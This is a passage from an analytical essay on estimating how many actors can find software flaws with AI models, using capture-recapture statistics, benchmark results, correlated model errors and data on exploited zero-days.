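| FreeBSD, remote login code | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, JPEG-XS video | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, network acknowledgements | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Linux, program synchronisation | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, H.264 video | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, broadcast streams | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
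| Total | 5 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The middle column is probably mislabelled. David and Gervais call the model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give, claude-opus-4-20250514, belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The identifier for Kimi K2 also points to a preview from mid-2025. If the identifiers are right, two of the three models were about a year old, so their scores are poor evidence of what attackers could do in 2026.

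The scoring was strict as well. A model could submit only one finding per file, so it failed if it reported a different real flaw. GPT-5.5 failed this way once, reporting the broadcast-stream flaw instead of the JPEG-XS flaw in the same file. Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave GPT-5.5 the right file for 21 known flaws in C and C++ programs, and it found 14 of them. Their harness let the model report everything it noticed, but these were different flaws and already public, so the model may have seen some of the fixes in training.

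Chance can also strongly affect results based on only three attempts. A model with a 50% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would miss it in all three one time in eight. David and Gervais acknowledge that their test cannot measure small chances of success.

Vidoc, a security company, had better results with other models. *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in three out of three runs. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Vidoc's system first divided files into sections and searched each one separately. Most attempts in David and Gervais's test failed because the model settled on other suspicious code thousands of lines away, which is less likely when a model has only a few hundred lines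 to check.

AISLE gave its models even more help by showing them only the relevant part of the OpenBSD code, as Fort had done with the FreeBSD flaw. David and Gervais located the OpenBSD flaw in a routine of 179 lines, about 4% of its file. According to Positive Technologies' *AI Code Review*, two of AISLE's models found it, including Kimi K2. When David and Gervais gave Kimi K2 the whole file, it failed all three times. AISLE may have used a different version of Kimi K2, but the amount of code is a likely reason for the difference.

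Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested models on one Mythos flaw, giving them either the whole file or only the faulty function. With the whole file, the best open model, Qwen 3.6, identified the right function in one of eight attempts. With only the faulty function, it matched the two best closed models in six of eight attempts and a weaker closed model in a seventh. Another open model, DeepSeek, failed all eight attempts even when given only the function.

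An attacker looking for a new flaw does not know where it is, and so cannot choose the right function in advance. The attacker could give the model every function in a program, one at a time, but would then have to check every false alarm. There could be a great many, because most of AISLE's models also flagged the repaired FreeBSD code. The results for isolated functions are therefore an upper limit on p, and only someone with a good way to check the alarms could approach it.

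The measured values of p can now be compared:

| Test | Flaws counted | Share found by one run |
|---|---|---|
| IT Business Net, on Echo | Estimated 288 potential issues in three projects | About 17%, average of three models |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | 265 confirmed flaws in one program | 4% to 46% |
| Wu and colleagues, wolfSSL | 64 vulnerabilities disclosed later | 5% to 52% |
| Wu and colleagues, Pillow | 21 vulnerabilities disclosed later | About 5% |
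| Semgrep | Known access-control flaws | 14% for Mythos, 38% for the best model |
| David and Gervais | Six Mythos flaws, right file supplied | 0% to 28% |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde, C and C++ | 21 known flaws, right file supplied | 19% to 81% |

The first five rows are closer to a real search, because nobody told the models where the flaws were. Even in those rows, p varies more than tenfold, and so would any estimate of the number of searchers.

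### How low overlap can produce many duplicates

Echo's three models found almost none of the same flaws, while maintainers complain that many people send them the same ones. Both can be true because maintainers receive reports from many more searchers. Two searchers form only one pair that might find the same flaw, but 20 searchers form 190 pairs, so duplicates can be likely across the group even when they are rare for any one pair.

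If every searcher has the same chance of finding every flaw, the share of found flaws with more than one finder grows like this:

| Searchers | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 3% | 9% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 10 | 4% | 21% | 62% |
| 20 | 9% | 41% | 90% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | nearly 100% |

If each searcher had a 17% chance of finding any given flaw, which is Echo's average, two searchers would share 9% of the flaws they found. With five searchers, a third of the flaws found would be found by more than one of them, which is the rate Bagnall estimated for Samba. If each searcher's chance were 1%, it would take about 75 searchers to reach that rate.

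In Galea Curmi and Wilde's data, an average run found only about a quarter of the 265 flaws, and no system found more than 60% of them in its two runs. Yet 227 of the flaws, or 86%, were each found by at least two of the 24 systems.

The number of searchers in that study is known, so the study can also be used to test the method for counting them. Over its two runs, an average system found 35% of the flaws. If all flaws were equally easy to find, a p of 35% and a rediscovery rate of 86% would imply eight searchers, but there were 24. The estimate is too low because some flaws are much harder to find than others. A flaw had more than eight finders on average, but 38 flaws had only one, which lowered the rediscovery rate. An analyst who knew the average p exactly would therefore still have missed two thirds of the searchers.

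Laboratory values of p also have limited use for interpreting field reports, because in all of these tests the experimenter pointed the system at the code. They measure the chance that someone already searching a program will find a flaw in it, but most people with a capable model never scan Samba. If five full scans explain Samba's duplicates, there could be five capable people in the world, or 500 of whom one in a hundred scanned Samba.

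## When finds are not independent

The formulas that turn rediscoveries into a number of searchers assume that each person's finds are independent of everyone else's. But finds can be correlated even between people who have never met. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 agent-written programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common cause was a geometry mistake that many agents made, drawing the circle that passes through three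 points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Agents from different companies went wrong in the same way at the same hard part of the task, without copying one another. Software flaws also have features that attract many searchers. Anything that makes searchers find the same flaws more often than chance usually inflates the estimated number of searchers, and anything that leads them to different flaws lowers it.

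### Unequal difficulty

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tested whether AI models find the same flaws in repeated runs. In one small project, the models found four familiar kinds of flaw in all 25 runs, including a database password written into the code. Almost anyone who searches will find flaws like these, so a few people can produce many duplicates.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the expected number of finders (λ) varies from flaw to flaw and follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities with many small values and a few large ones. Its shape parameter, a, sets how uneven the values are. With a = 0.5, half the flaws have less than half the average λ, and a tenth have more than 2.7 times the average. If m is the average, the chance that nobody finds a flaw is (1 + m/a)^(−a), and the chance that exactly one person does is m(1 + m/a)^(−a−1). The rediscovery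 rate is then

r = 1 − m(1 + m/a)^(−a−1) / (1 − (1 + m/a)^(−a)).

If a third of the flaws found have more than one finder, and all flaws are equally hard to find, the average number of finders per flaw (m), counting flaws nobody found, is about 0.76. Under one model in which difficulty varies, m is about 0.37. If each searcher finds 5% of all the flaws, the estimated number of searchers then falls from 15 to seven.

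Both versions fit the same 534 found flaws, 178 of them rediscovered:

| People who found the flaw | Flaws, equal difficulty | Flaws, unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 466 | about 1,680 |
| 1 | 356 | 356 |
| 2 | 136 | 113 |
| 3 or more | 42 | 65 |

An analyst who knows only the rediscovery rate cannot tell which column applies. The full counts help because uneven difficulty produces more flaws with three or more finders, as the last row shows. In the older Chrome data, about 20% of the rediscovered flaws had three or more finders. A gamma distribution with a = 0.5 predicts 12%, so even this much unevenness does not fully explain the data.

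Uneven difficulty does not always push the estimate up:

| Rediscovery rate | Average finders per flaw, equal difficulty | Average finders per flaw, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 33% | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 67% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 86% | 3.1 | 8.7 |

When rediscovery is rare, most repeats come from a few easy flaws, and assuming that all flaws are equally hard to find can nearly triple the estimate. When rediscovery is common, people have found the easy flaws many times, but hard flaws with only one finder lower the rate and make the estimate too low, as happened with Galea Curmi and Wilde's laboratory data. The field rates measured so far are all well below 67%, so estimates based on them are probably too high.

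Part of this error disappears if the analyst measures p, each searcher's chance of finding a flaw, on flaws already found in the field, because those are easier than average too. In the example, someone who finds 5% of all flaws would find about 12% of these. Dividing the equal-difficulty figure of 0.76 by 12% gives six or seven searchers, close to the correct seven. This works only if the flaws that are easy for the test searcher are also easy for the people in the field.

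### Many users of one model

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and one company's AI model can find 100 of them. A hundred people each run the model once, and each run has a 5% chance of finding each of those 100 flaws. Together, the users will find nearly all 100, and 97% of the flaws they find will have more than one finder. An analyst who knew the 5% figure could correctly estimate that about a hundred people were searching. But only one developer has built the capability, and withdrawing its model would stop all hundred users.

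Now suppose that 50 of these people switch to a second company's model, which is just as good and can also find 100 flaws, only ten of which the first model can find. The capability has spread from one developer to two, yet the rediscovery rate falls from 97% to 79%, because the same people's finds are now divided among more flaws. If the overlap were 50 flaws instead of ten, the rate would be about 85%.

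The duplicates here measure how many people use each model and how heavily they use it. To learn about developers, the analyst has to know which model each finder used. Two users of the same model have a 5% chance of sharing any given find, compared with 0.5% for users of different models that can both find ten of the same flaws. Matches between users of the same model show only that it is popular, whereas many matches between users of different models would show that both models can find those flaws.

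Researchers who use AI models as graders have measured how little repeated answers from similar models add. If n answers have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges, made by combining models with different prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives its result for nine models from seven families. For repeated ratings by a single model, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. With the same correlations, a hundred would be worth no more than two.

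The exact figures should not be applied to searching for flaws, because a grader gives a verdict on every item, whereas two runs of a flaw-finding system may look in different places. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, most systems' two runs shared only about half their findings. The figures also describe the amount of evidence, not the number of people, so a hundred attackers using one model should still be counted as a hundred.

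Models from different developers are not independent either. In *SynthAVE*'s panel, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of five programs vote on each answer. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, and 24% when they came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

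*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 300 models and found that they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. More accurate models were also more alike in their errors. If this also holds for finding flaws, duplicate finds will become more common as models improve, even if the number of developers and users doesn't change.

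### Common hints, and searchers who keep apart

News also influences where people choose to look. Imagine 100 searchers and 50 projects with 100 flaws each, where anyone who searches a project has a 5% chance of finding each of its flaws. With two searchers on every project, about 3% of the flaws found are found by both searchers. Then somebody publishes a spectacular flaw in one project, and 51 of the searchers go there, leaving one on each of the others. The rediscovery rate across all 50 projects rises to 22%. An analyst who assumed that searchers were evenly spread would infer about ten per project, or 500 in all, even though there are still only 100 and their skill hasn't changed.

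In the spring of 2026, the disclosure of Copy Fail led others to Dirty Frag in one part of the Linux kernel. This effect may be general. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that the kernel's documentation, which Tarreau drafted, now includes a warning that findings made with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". If two people find the same flaw at random times during a 90-day embargo, the chance that they find it on the same day is about 1 in 90. Frequent same-day reports therefore suggest a common trigger, such as a new model or a recent change to the code. They are weaker evidence when maintainers fix flaws quickly, because if a flaw stays open for five days, one pair of reports in five will arrive on the same day by chance. The documentation doesn't include counts that would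 show whether same-day reports are more common than chance would predict.

The kernel's new rules ask people to treat flaws found with AI as public, which will change the number of duplicates. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* reports that Torvalds had argued such flaws are "pretty much by definition not secret". Public trackers tend to record fewer duplicates than private lists, so the count may fall even if the number of finders stays the same.

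Searchers may also avoid one another. Bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a hunter has a reason to pick obscure targets or unusual methods. In the example with 50 projects, if the two people on each project split its code between them, they would never find the same flaw, and the rediscovery rate would be zero even though there are still a hundred capable people. Different search habits also reduce overlap. *PROBE* (2026) found that AI coding agents find different bugs from the ones that maintainers fix, so lists from AI users and human developers may have little in common even if both groups are large.

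Deliberately avoiding flaws that others are likely to find matters most for the actors governments worry about. An intelligence service that wants to keep the flaws it holds secret could run the popular models first and discard every flaw they find. The remaining flaws would rarely match anyone else's reports, so a rediscovery rate would largely fail to detect the service.

### Three or more lists

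Statisticians who count hidden populations have dealt with linked samples for decades. Their usual methods use lists of the population's members. To count actors this way, an analyst would need lists of actors, such as the people Microsoft, Google and the Linux developers have each credited with finding flaws.

With lists of actors, the errors run in the opposite direction. A full-time bounty hunter who appears on Microsoft's list is more likely than others to appear on Google's too, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated population too small. Specialists who work on only one company's products reduce the overlap and make the estimate too large. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives medical examples of both. Hospital records and death certificates both tend to include the most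 severe cases of a disease, so they overlap more than chance would predict. Two clinics that turn away patients from each other's districts share fewer patients than chance would predict.

Geer's frogs show what is at stake. The biologist caught 35 frogs only in the first catch, 56 only in the second and 6 in both. The number she never caught is

odds ratio × 35 × 56 / 6,

where the odds ratio measures the link between the catches. An odds ratio of 1 means that catching a frog once has no bearing on catching it again, and it gives 327 uncaught frogs and a total of 424. If some frogs are bolder than others and the odds ratio is 2, the total is 750. If frogs learn to avoid the net and it is 0.5, the total is 260. All three fit her two catches perfectly.

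A third list lets the analyst estimate some of these links. A log-linear model writes the logarithm of the expected number of people with each combination of lists as a sum of terms. There is a baseline, a term for each list, a term for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than chance, and a term for all three together. Three lists produce seven observed counts, but the full model has eight terms, so the analyst has to drop one, normally the last. The number on no list is then

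n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × n₁₂₃ / (n₁₂ × n₁₃ × n₂₃),

where n₁ is the number on the first list only, n₁₂ the number on the first two only, and so on.

The result can depend on very few cases. Mitchell reported that one issue was found by all three of Echo's AI models, 20 by exactly two, and 100 by only one. If those 20 and 100 were spread evenly across the models, the formula would give 125 unfound issues. It would give 250 if all three models had found two issues in common instead of one, and zero if they had found none in common.

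Adding more lists does not remove the need for an assumption. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains what analysts assume when they drop the last term, the interaction among all the lists. With two lists, they assume that the lists are independent. With three, they assume that the link between the first two is equally strong for people on the third list and people not on it. With four, the assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, and an analyst will struggle to judge whether it is plausible.

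Researchers reanalysed four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999, which together name 4,400 people. When they dropped the four-way interaction term from their model, they estimated 16,941 deaths. The estimate was 9,691 when they instead assumed that two of the lists, both compiled from separate interviews with refugees, were independent of each other. They prefer the second assumption because of how the interviewers worked, which the lists don't record.

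### Why the data cannot supply the missing count

The lists are compatible with any number of unlisted people, because adding one more changes none of the observed counts. To estimate that number, the analyst must assume some relationship between the people who appear and the people who don't, and can't test that assumption using only data on the people who appear. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that if nobody can justify such an assumption for a particular dataset, "no estimate of the population size should be produced" from it.

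The same difficulty arises if the lists are independent but some members of the population are harder to detect. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, worked out what a biologist would see in five surveys under two common assumptions about how catchability varies among animals. Of the animals seen at least once, the expected shares seen once, twice, three, four and five times were:

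| | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Never seen, per 100 seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal distribution | 38.1% | 23.1% | 16.5% | 12.8% | 9.5% | 83 |
| Beta distribution | 38.1% | 23.1% | 16.6% | 12.7% | 9.5% | 156 |

The second row implies almost twice as many unseen animals as the first, but only an enormous survey could tell the two apart. Link also constructed a pair of distributions that produce exactly the same expected shares but different numbers of unseen animals, even though every animal has at least a 5% chance of being seen. No method based on sightings can count animals that have no chance of being seen, and the same problem applies to actors who never report a flaw.

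Other statisticians have shown what can still be estimated despite Link's result. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini prove in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models* that the data determine the answer if the analyst first assumes one of several standard families of distributions. That helps only someone with a reason to prefer one family, and nobody has one for software flaws or hackers. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) show in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that without such an assumption, one standard estimate of the undetected share settles on the highest lower bound the data allow. An analyst can therefore learn a minimum, which Chao's formula also provides, but not how far the true number exceeds it.

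Another approach is to record how members of the population differ and assume independence only among similar members. For finders, this could mean comparing people who used the same model on the same kind of software. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes this and the log-linear model as the two main approaches in use. This approach requires the analyst to record every difference that matters, but an actor's budget and skill are usually secret.

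Sun and colleagues accept the uncertainty and report a range. They ask the analyst for limits on how strong the dependence could be, and then calculate every population size that those limits allow. They illustrate their notation with an invented population of 100, of whom three lists contain 51. Putting their counts into the three-list formula gives

13 × 14 × 13 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 4) ≈ 74

unseen people, when the true number is 49. If the analyst allows the dropped term to change the answer by up to a factor of two either way, the unseen number is between 37 and 148 and the total between 88 and 199. The range contains the truth, and it is wide because the analyst admitted to knowing little about the dependence. Sampling error would make it wider still.

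Finds that arrive in clumps need a different correction. One person's scan may produce 20 reports in an afternoon, and treating these as 20 separate pieces of evidence makes the interval around an estimate too narrow. The analyst can measure the variance of the counts across groups, such as weeks or projects, and divide it by the variance expected from chance. The interval should widen by about the square root of this ratio, so a ratio of 4 makes it about twice as wide. The correction does not change the estimate itself, so it cannot remove a bias that affects every group alike.

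### A test with a known answer

The true size of most hidden populations is never learned, so estimates of it can't be checked. Theodoro's study of AI agents' logs allows a check because a separate program kept the true count of actions. In its live test, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, and three sources recorded what happened. Two were message logs that reached the analyst through separate relays. The third was the end state, meaning whatever had visibly changed by the end of the run. In the main condition, Theodoro shut down both relays at once and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were in none of the three records.

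Theodoro chose the estimation method in advance. The method allowed for the possibility that the two message logs missed the same actions, assumed that the end state missed actions independently of the logs, and widened the interval for clumped losses. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but set 23 aside because they failed integrity checks, mostly for messages sent late. If all 23 count as failures, the rate falls to about 90%, which is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it. But most of the 23 failed when the laptop running the test had gone to sleep or was low on battery, and 20 of them left complete records. The interval contained the true count in 19 of those 20, so setting the 23 runs aside probably did not hide a weakness. The runs also reused many of the same sessions, so they provide less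 evidence than 277 independent tests would.

To work reliably, the method needed a different kind of record alongside the two message logs. When Theodoro used only the logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. The same outage had interrupted both logs, so they overlapped heavily and little seemed to be missing.

In simulations on recorded sessions, Theodoro then made losses depend slightly on the type of action. The logs became more likely to lose operations that the end state could not show:

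| Extra loss for those operations | Share of 95% intervals containing the true count |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.7% |
| 20% | 18.7% |
| 30% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 51.7% |
| 80% | 90.7% |

At 20% the intervals were barely wider than with no extra loss, and the output did not show that four out of five were wrong. (A repeat with different random numbers gave 25.4%.) Larger differences produced wider intervals, and at 80% the average interval spanned about 1,900 actions instead of 39. These intervals usually contained the true value but were too wide to be useful. Mild dependence was more dangerous than strong dependence because the estimate still looked precise.

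The clump correction also had clear limits. When simulated outages removed 12 consecutive actions at a time, it raised the share of correct intervals from 57% to 95%. When all three records of a session shared one loss rate, it raised the share only from 43% to 50%. Theodoro also tried a range similar to Sun and colleagues' on the live runs. Assuming independence gave intervals about 24 actions wide, which were correct in 250 of 277 runs. Allowing an odds ratio of up to 1.5 widened the intervals to 40 actions and made them correct in 271 runs. Theodoro picked the limit of 1.5 after seeing the results, which an analyst counting actors could not do.

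Counting actors also requires a different kind of source. Two bounty programmes resemble the two message logs, since an actor who keeps quiet is missing from both for the same reason, so adding a third programme would not help much. A record of flaws that attackers have used would be closer to the end state because it does not depend on anyone's decision to report, although it misses flaws that attackers are saving for later.

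Theodoro's condition that losses must not depend on the type of action also has an equivalent for finders, which is that those who report must resemble those who don't, both in what they find and in how often the other source would reveal them. A difference of a fifth was enough to ruin the estimate for logs, and the difference between a bounty hunter and a military hacking unit is surely larger. Theodoro concludes that an auditor has to check such conditions by examining how the logs are set up, because the estimate itself doesn't show when one of them fails, but nobody has access to the whole set-up for actors.

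Agent logs are also a much easier case. Each message carries an identifier that the analyst can match exactly, whereas one hacker may use several names. Nobody in the live test was trying to hide. The records missed only about 7% of the actions, so an analyst who guessed twice the true number of missing actions would have overstated the total by 7%. If only one capable actor in ten appears in public reports, the same mistake overstates the total by 90%.

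## Actors who find flaws and do not report them

Duplicate reports come only from people who report the flaws they find. Intelligence services, criminals and companies that sell exploits rarely do, since a patch would make their exploits worthless. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a review by Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. According to SecurityWeek, Google could attribute the use of 42 of the 90. Sellers of commercial spyware used 15 and probably another three, and state espionage groups used 12 and probably another three.

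Suppose 15 people report flaws to a project and each has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw, so the average flaw has 0.75 finders. Now add 100 intelligence officers who are equally good at searching but never report what they find. The average flaw now has 5.75 finders, but the project receives the same reports. Any formula that uses only those reports must therefore give the same answer with or without the officers. If the officers reported even one find in a thousand, their presence would be detectable in a long enough record.

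### Flaws that attackers were already using

The obvious remedy is to compile a second list, of flaws that attackers have used, and compare it with the defenders' list using the capture-recapture method from biology. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws and later learn that attackers were already using 20 of them. If the defenders' finds are a fair sample of all the flaws, attackers held about 2% of the total.

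In the Poisson model, the share of flaws that at least one attacker has found is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is now the average number of attackers who find a given flaw. A share of 2% gives a λ of about 0.02. If each attacker has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, there are about two attackers.

This assumes that somebody notices every attack and can show that it began before the defenders found the flaw. Let d be the chance that both happen for a flaw that attackers hold. The true share is then the observed share divided by d:

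λ = −ln(1 − observed share / d).

For the same 20 cases in 1,000, the results are:

| Chance that a held flaw comes to light (d) | Share of flaws that attackers hold | Average attackers per flaw (λ) | Attackers, if each finds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.02 | 2 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.04 | 4 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.22 | 22 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.51 | 51 |
| 2% | 100% | no upper limit | no upper limit |

If only one held flaw in ten comes to light, there are 22 attackers instead of two. A rate of 10% is not especially pessimistic. Attackers might have used half the flaws they hold, defenders might notice 40% of those uses, and investigators might date the first attack in half of those cases. Multiplying these three rates gives 10%.

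*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) provides one of the few measurements related to d. The researchers took malicious files that exploited known flaws and searched records from 11 million computers to find when those files first appeared. For 18 flaws, the files were in circulation before anyone disclosed the flaw. Only seven of the 18 were already known as zero-day attacks, which suggests people had noticed about 39% of them. With so few cases, the 95% range is roughly 17% to 64%.

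Even 39% is probably too high, because the study could include only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed. It would miss a flaw that attackers used undetected for years, or one they were saving for later. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, so an analyst who dated each attack from the day somebody noticed it could be wrong by most of a year. Many flaws that attackers used first would then look as if defenders had found them first.

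The chance of noticing an attack also depends on the target. Stone (2022), in Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, found only two known zero-day attacks on messaging apps since mid-2014, and none on cloud services or on the Wi-Fi and cellular chips in phones. She thought that attackers were certainly interested in messaging apps and that some of the data was missing. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) explains why "zero-click" attacks, which work without the victim doing anything, are the hardest to see. They go directly to one phone, often with no website that anyone else could inspect, and may finish before the phone shows that a message has arrived. Nobody publicly disclosed a zero-click attack in 2022, although Google knew that several attackers were using them.

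The chance, d, also changes over time. Project Zero's list grew from 25 zero-days in 2020 to 58 in 2021, and Stone attributes most of the increase to better detection and more disclosure. Twelve of the 58 came from anonymous reporters, and the public probably learned of those attacks only because Apple and Google's Android team had recently begun to mention exploitation in their security bulletins. An analyst who assumed a constant d would have concluded that attackers' use of zero-days had more than doubled.

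### Attacks that follow disclosure

In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck tested whether attackers were using flaws found with AI. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a collection from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Of the 1,061 flaws in the combined set, 14 (1.3%) were confirmed to have been exploited. For comparison, the number of all flaws newly known to be exploited was 1.4% of the number published in the same period. Attackers had used one of the 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing.

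Most exploitation is not rediscovery, because it begins after disclosure, when attackers can work from the announcement, the patch or someone else's demonstration. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that attackers already held 1.3% of the flaws that AI tools find.

A flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-support product, followed the usual order of events. SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Targeted by Hackers Within 24 Hours of PoC Release* reports that researchers at Hacktron AI found it in late January 2026 and that BeyondTrust announced patches on 6 February. A demonstration exploit appeared online four days later, and attacks began within a day. According to Intel 471, attackers reportedly did not use the flaw as a zero-day. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists BeyondTrust among the products whose AI-found flaws attackers exploited, so this flaw is probably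 one of the 14. The attackers showed that they could use a published exploit, which takes much less ability than finding the flaw.

VulnCheck does not say how many of the 14 flaws attackers were using before publication, but it gives the timing for all 495 flaws that it added to its list of exploited flaws in those six months:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
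| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

If the 14 followed the same pattern, attackers were using about three of them by the day of publication. That is 0.3% of the 1,061. With a d of 10%, attackers would have held about 3% of the flaws, or an average of 0.03 attackers per flaw.

This figure could be too high. Attackers who struck on the day of publication may have read the announcement that morning, and in other cases a researcher may have found the flaw by investigating an attack, so the defenders' find was not independent. The figure could also be too low, because the table dates the evidence rather than the first attack, and some flaws in the later rows may also have been in use before publication.

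*AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) cites a much higher share from a project called Zero Day Clock, which put zero-days at more than 80% of exploited flaws in July 2026. If that share applied to the 14 AI-found flaws, 11 of them would be early cases instead of three. Geenens works for Radware, which sells security products, but the larger problem is that the calculation depends on this share and the two sources differ on it more than threefold.

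VulnCheck also runs decoys, real computers with known weaknesses, to see who attacks them. The decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. By the biologist's net calculation, CISA's list included about 20% of the exploited flaws that decoys can detect. Decoys mostly detect flaws that attackers use against any vulnerable machine they can reach. A spy who attacks one diplomat's phone will never touch a decoy, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how often anyone notices that kind of attack.

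### Cases in which both sides had the same flaw

Google wrote in 2023 that researchers were increasingly reporting flaws that attackers later turned out to be using, and that different attackers were increasingly using the same flaws. It said it could not measure the exact rate, but cited security bulletins that credited several finders for one flaw, different exploits that used the same zero-day, and accounts of the same trend from researchers working for attackers and for defenders. It thought published research might be giving many people the same idea. Two exploits could also use the same flaw because their users bought from the same seller, in which case there was only one finder.

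The best-known cases don't establish that an attacker and a defender found a flaw independently. In July 2022 the security researcher Man Yue Mo reported a flaw in ARM's Mali graphics chips to the Android team. ARM released a fix in October, and in November Google discovered that attackers were using the flaw. Without the date of the first attack, we can't tell whether they found it independently, perhaps before Mo did, or worked it out from ARM's fix, which Android did not pass on to users until April 2023.

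Stone describes a similar case involving Apple computers. Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi found a flaw in December 2020 while looking for relatives of an older one, and presented it at a conference the following April. An attack found in 2021 exploited the same flaw with the same technique. The attackers may have learned from the talk, or both groups may have started from the older flaw, as the finders of Dirty Frag started from Copy Fail.

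Attackers' preparations led Google to a critical flaw in the database program SQLite, so its find was not independent, although Google's July 2025 account made it seem a clearer collision. In that account, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025) wrote that the company's AI agent Big Sleep had helped find a flaw "known only to threat actors". The attackers intended to use it soon, and Google reported it in time for a patch. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's analysts had first found signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day, but could not tell what the flaw was. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it.

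An analyst who searched official records for flaws under active attack could make the opposite error, because they would not learn that attackers had held this one. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) credits Vlad Stolyarov, a Google threat analyst, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". CISA's entry in the record gives the exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept), which means that a demonstration exists but not that attacks are under way.

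On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once. It bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, although an attacker still needed a valid password. The tool's developer had written in an exception that wrongly treated certain users as trusted. Google says AI models are good at detecting this sort of contradiction, which older scanning tools tend to miss.

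Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. The code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. This is stronger evidence that a model helped write the exploit than that it helped find the flaw. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that Google had not yet determined whether AI had made the discovery. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called the case "probably the tip of the iceberg", but a single case can't show how many others there are. Google learned of the flaw from the criminals' own exploit, so this was not an independent rediscovery. It does show that at least one criminal group had an AI-assisted zero-day exploit and had told no vendor about the flaw.

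### Why the two lists cover different flaws

Exploited flaws differ in kind from reported ones, as Atefi and colleagues found in browsers. In VulnCheck's data, a third of the exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins. Many of the famous flaws found by AI were in operating systems, browsers and code libraries. Part of the difference comes from who monitors for exploitation. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that catalogue WordPress flaws, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws.

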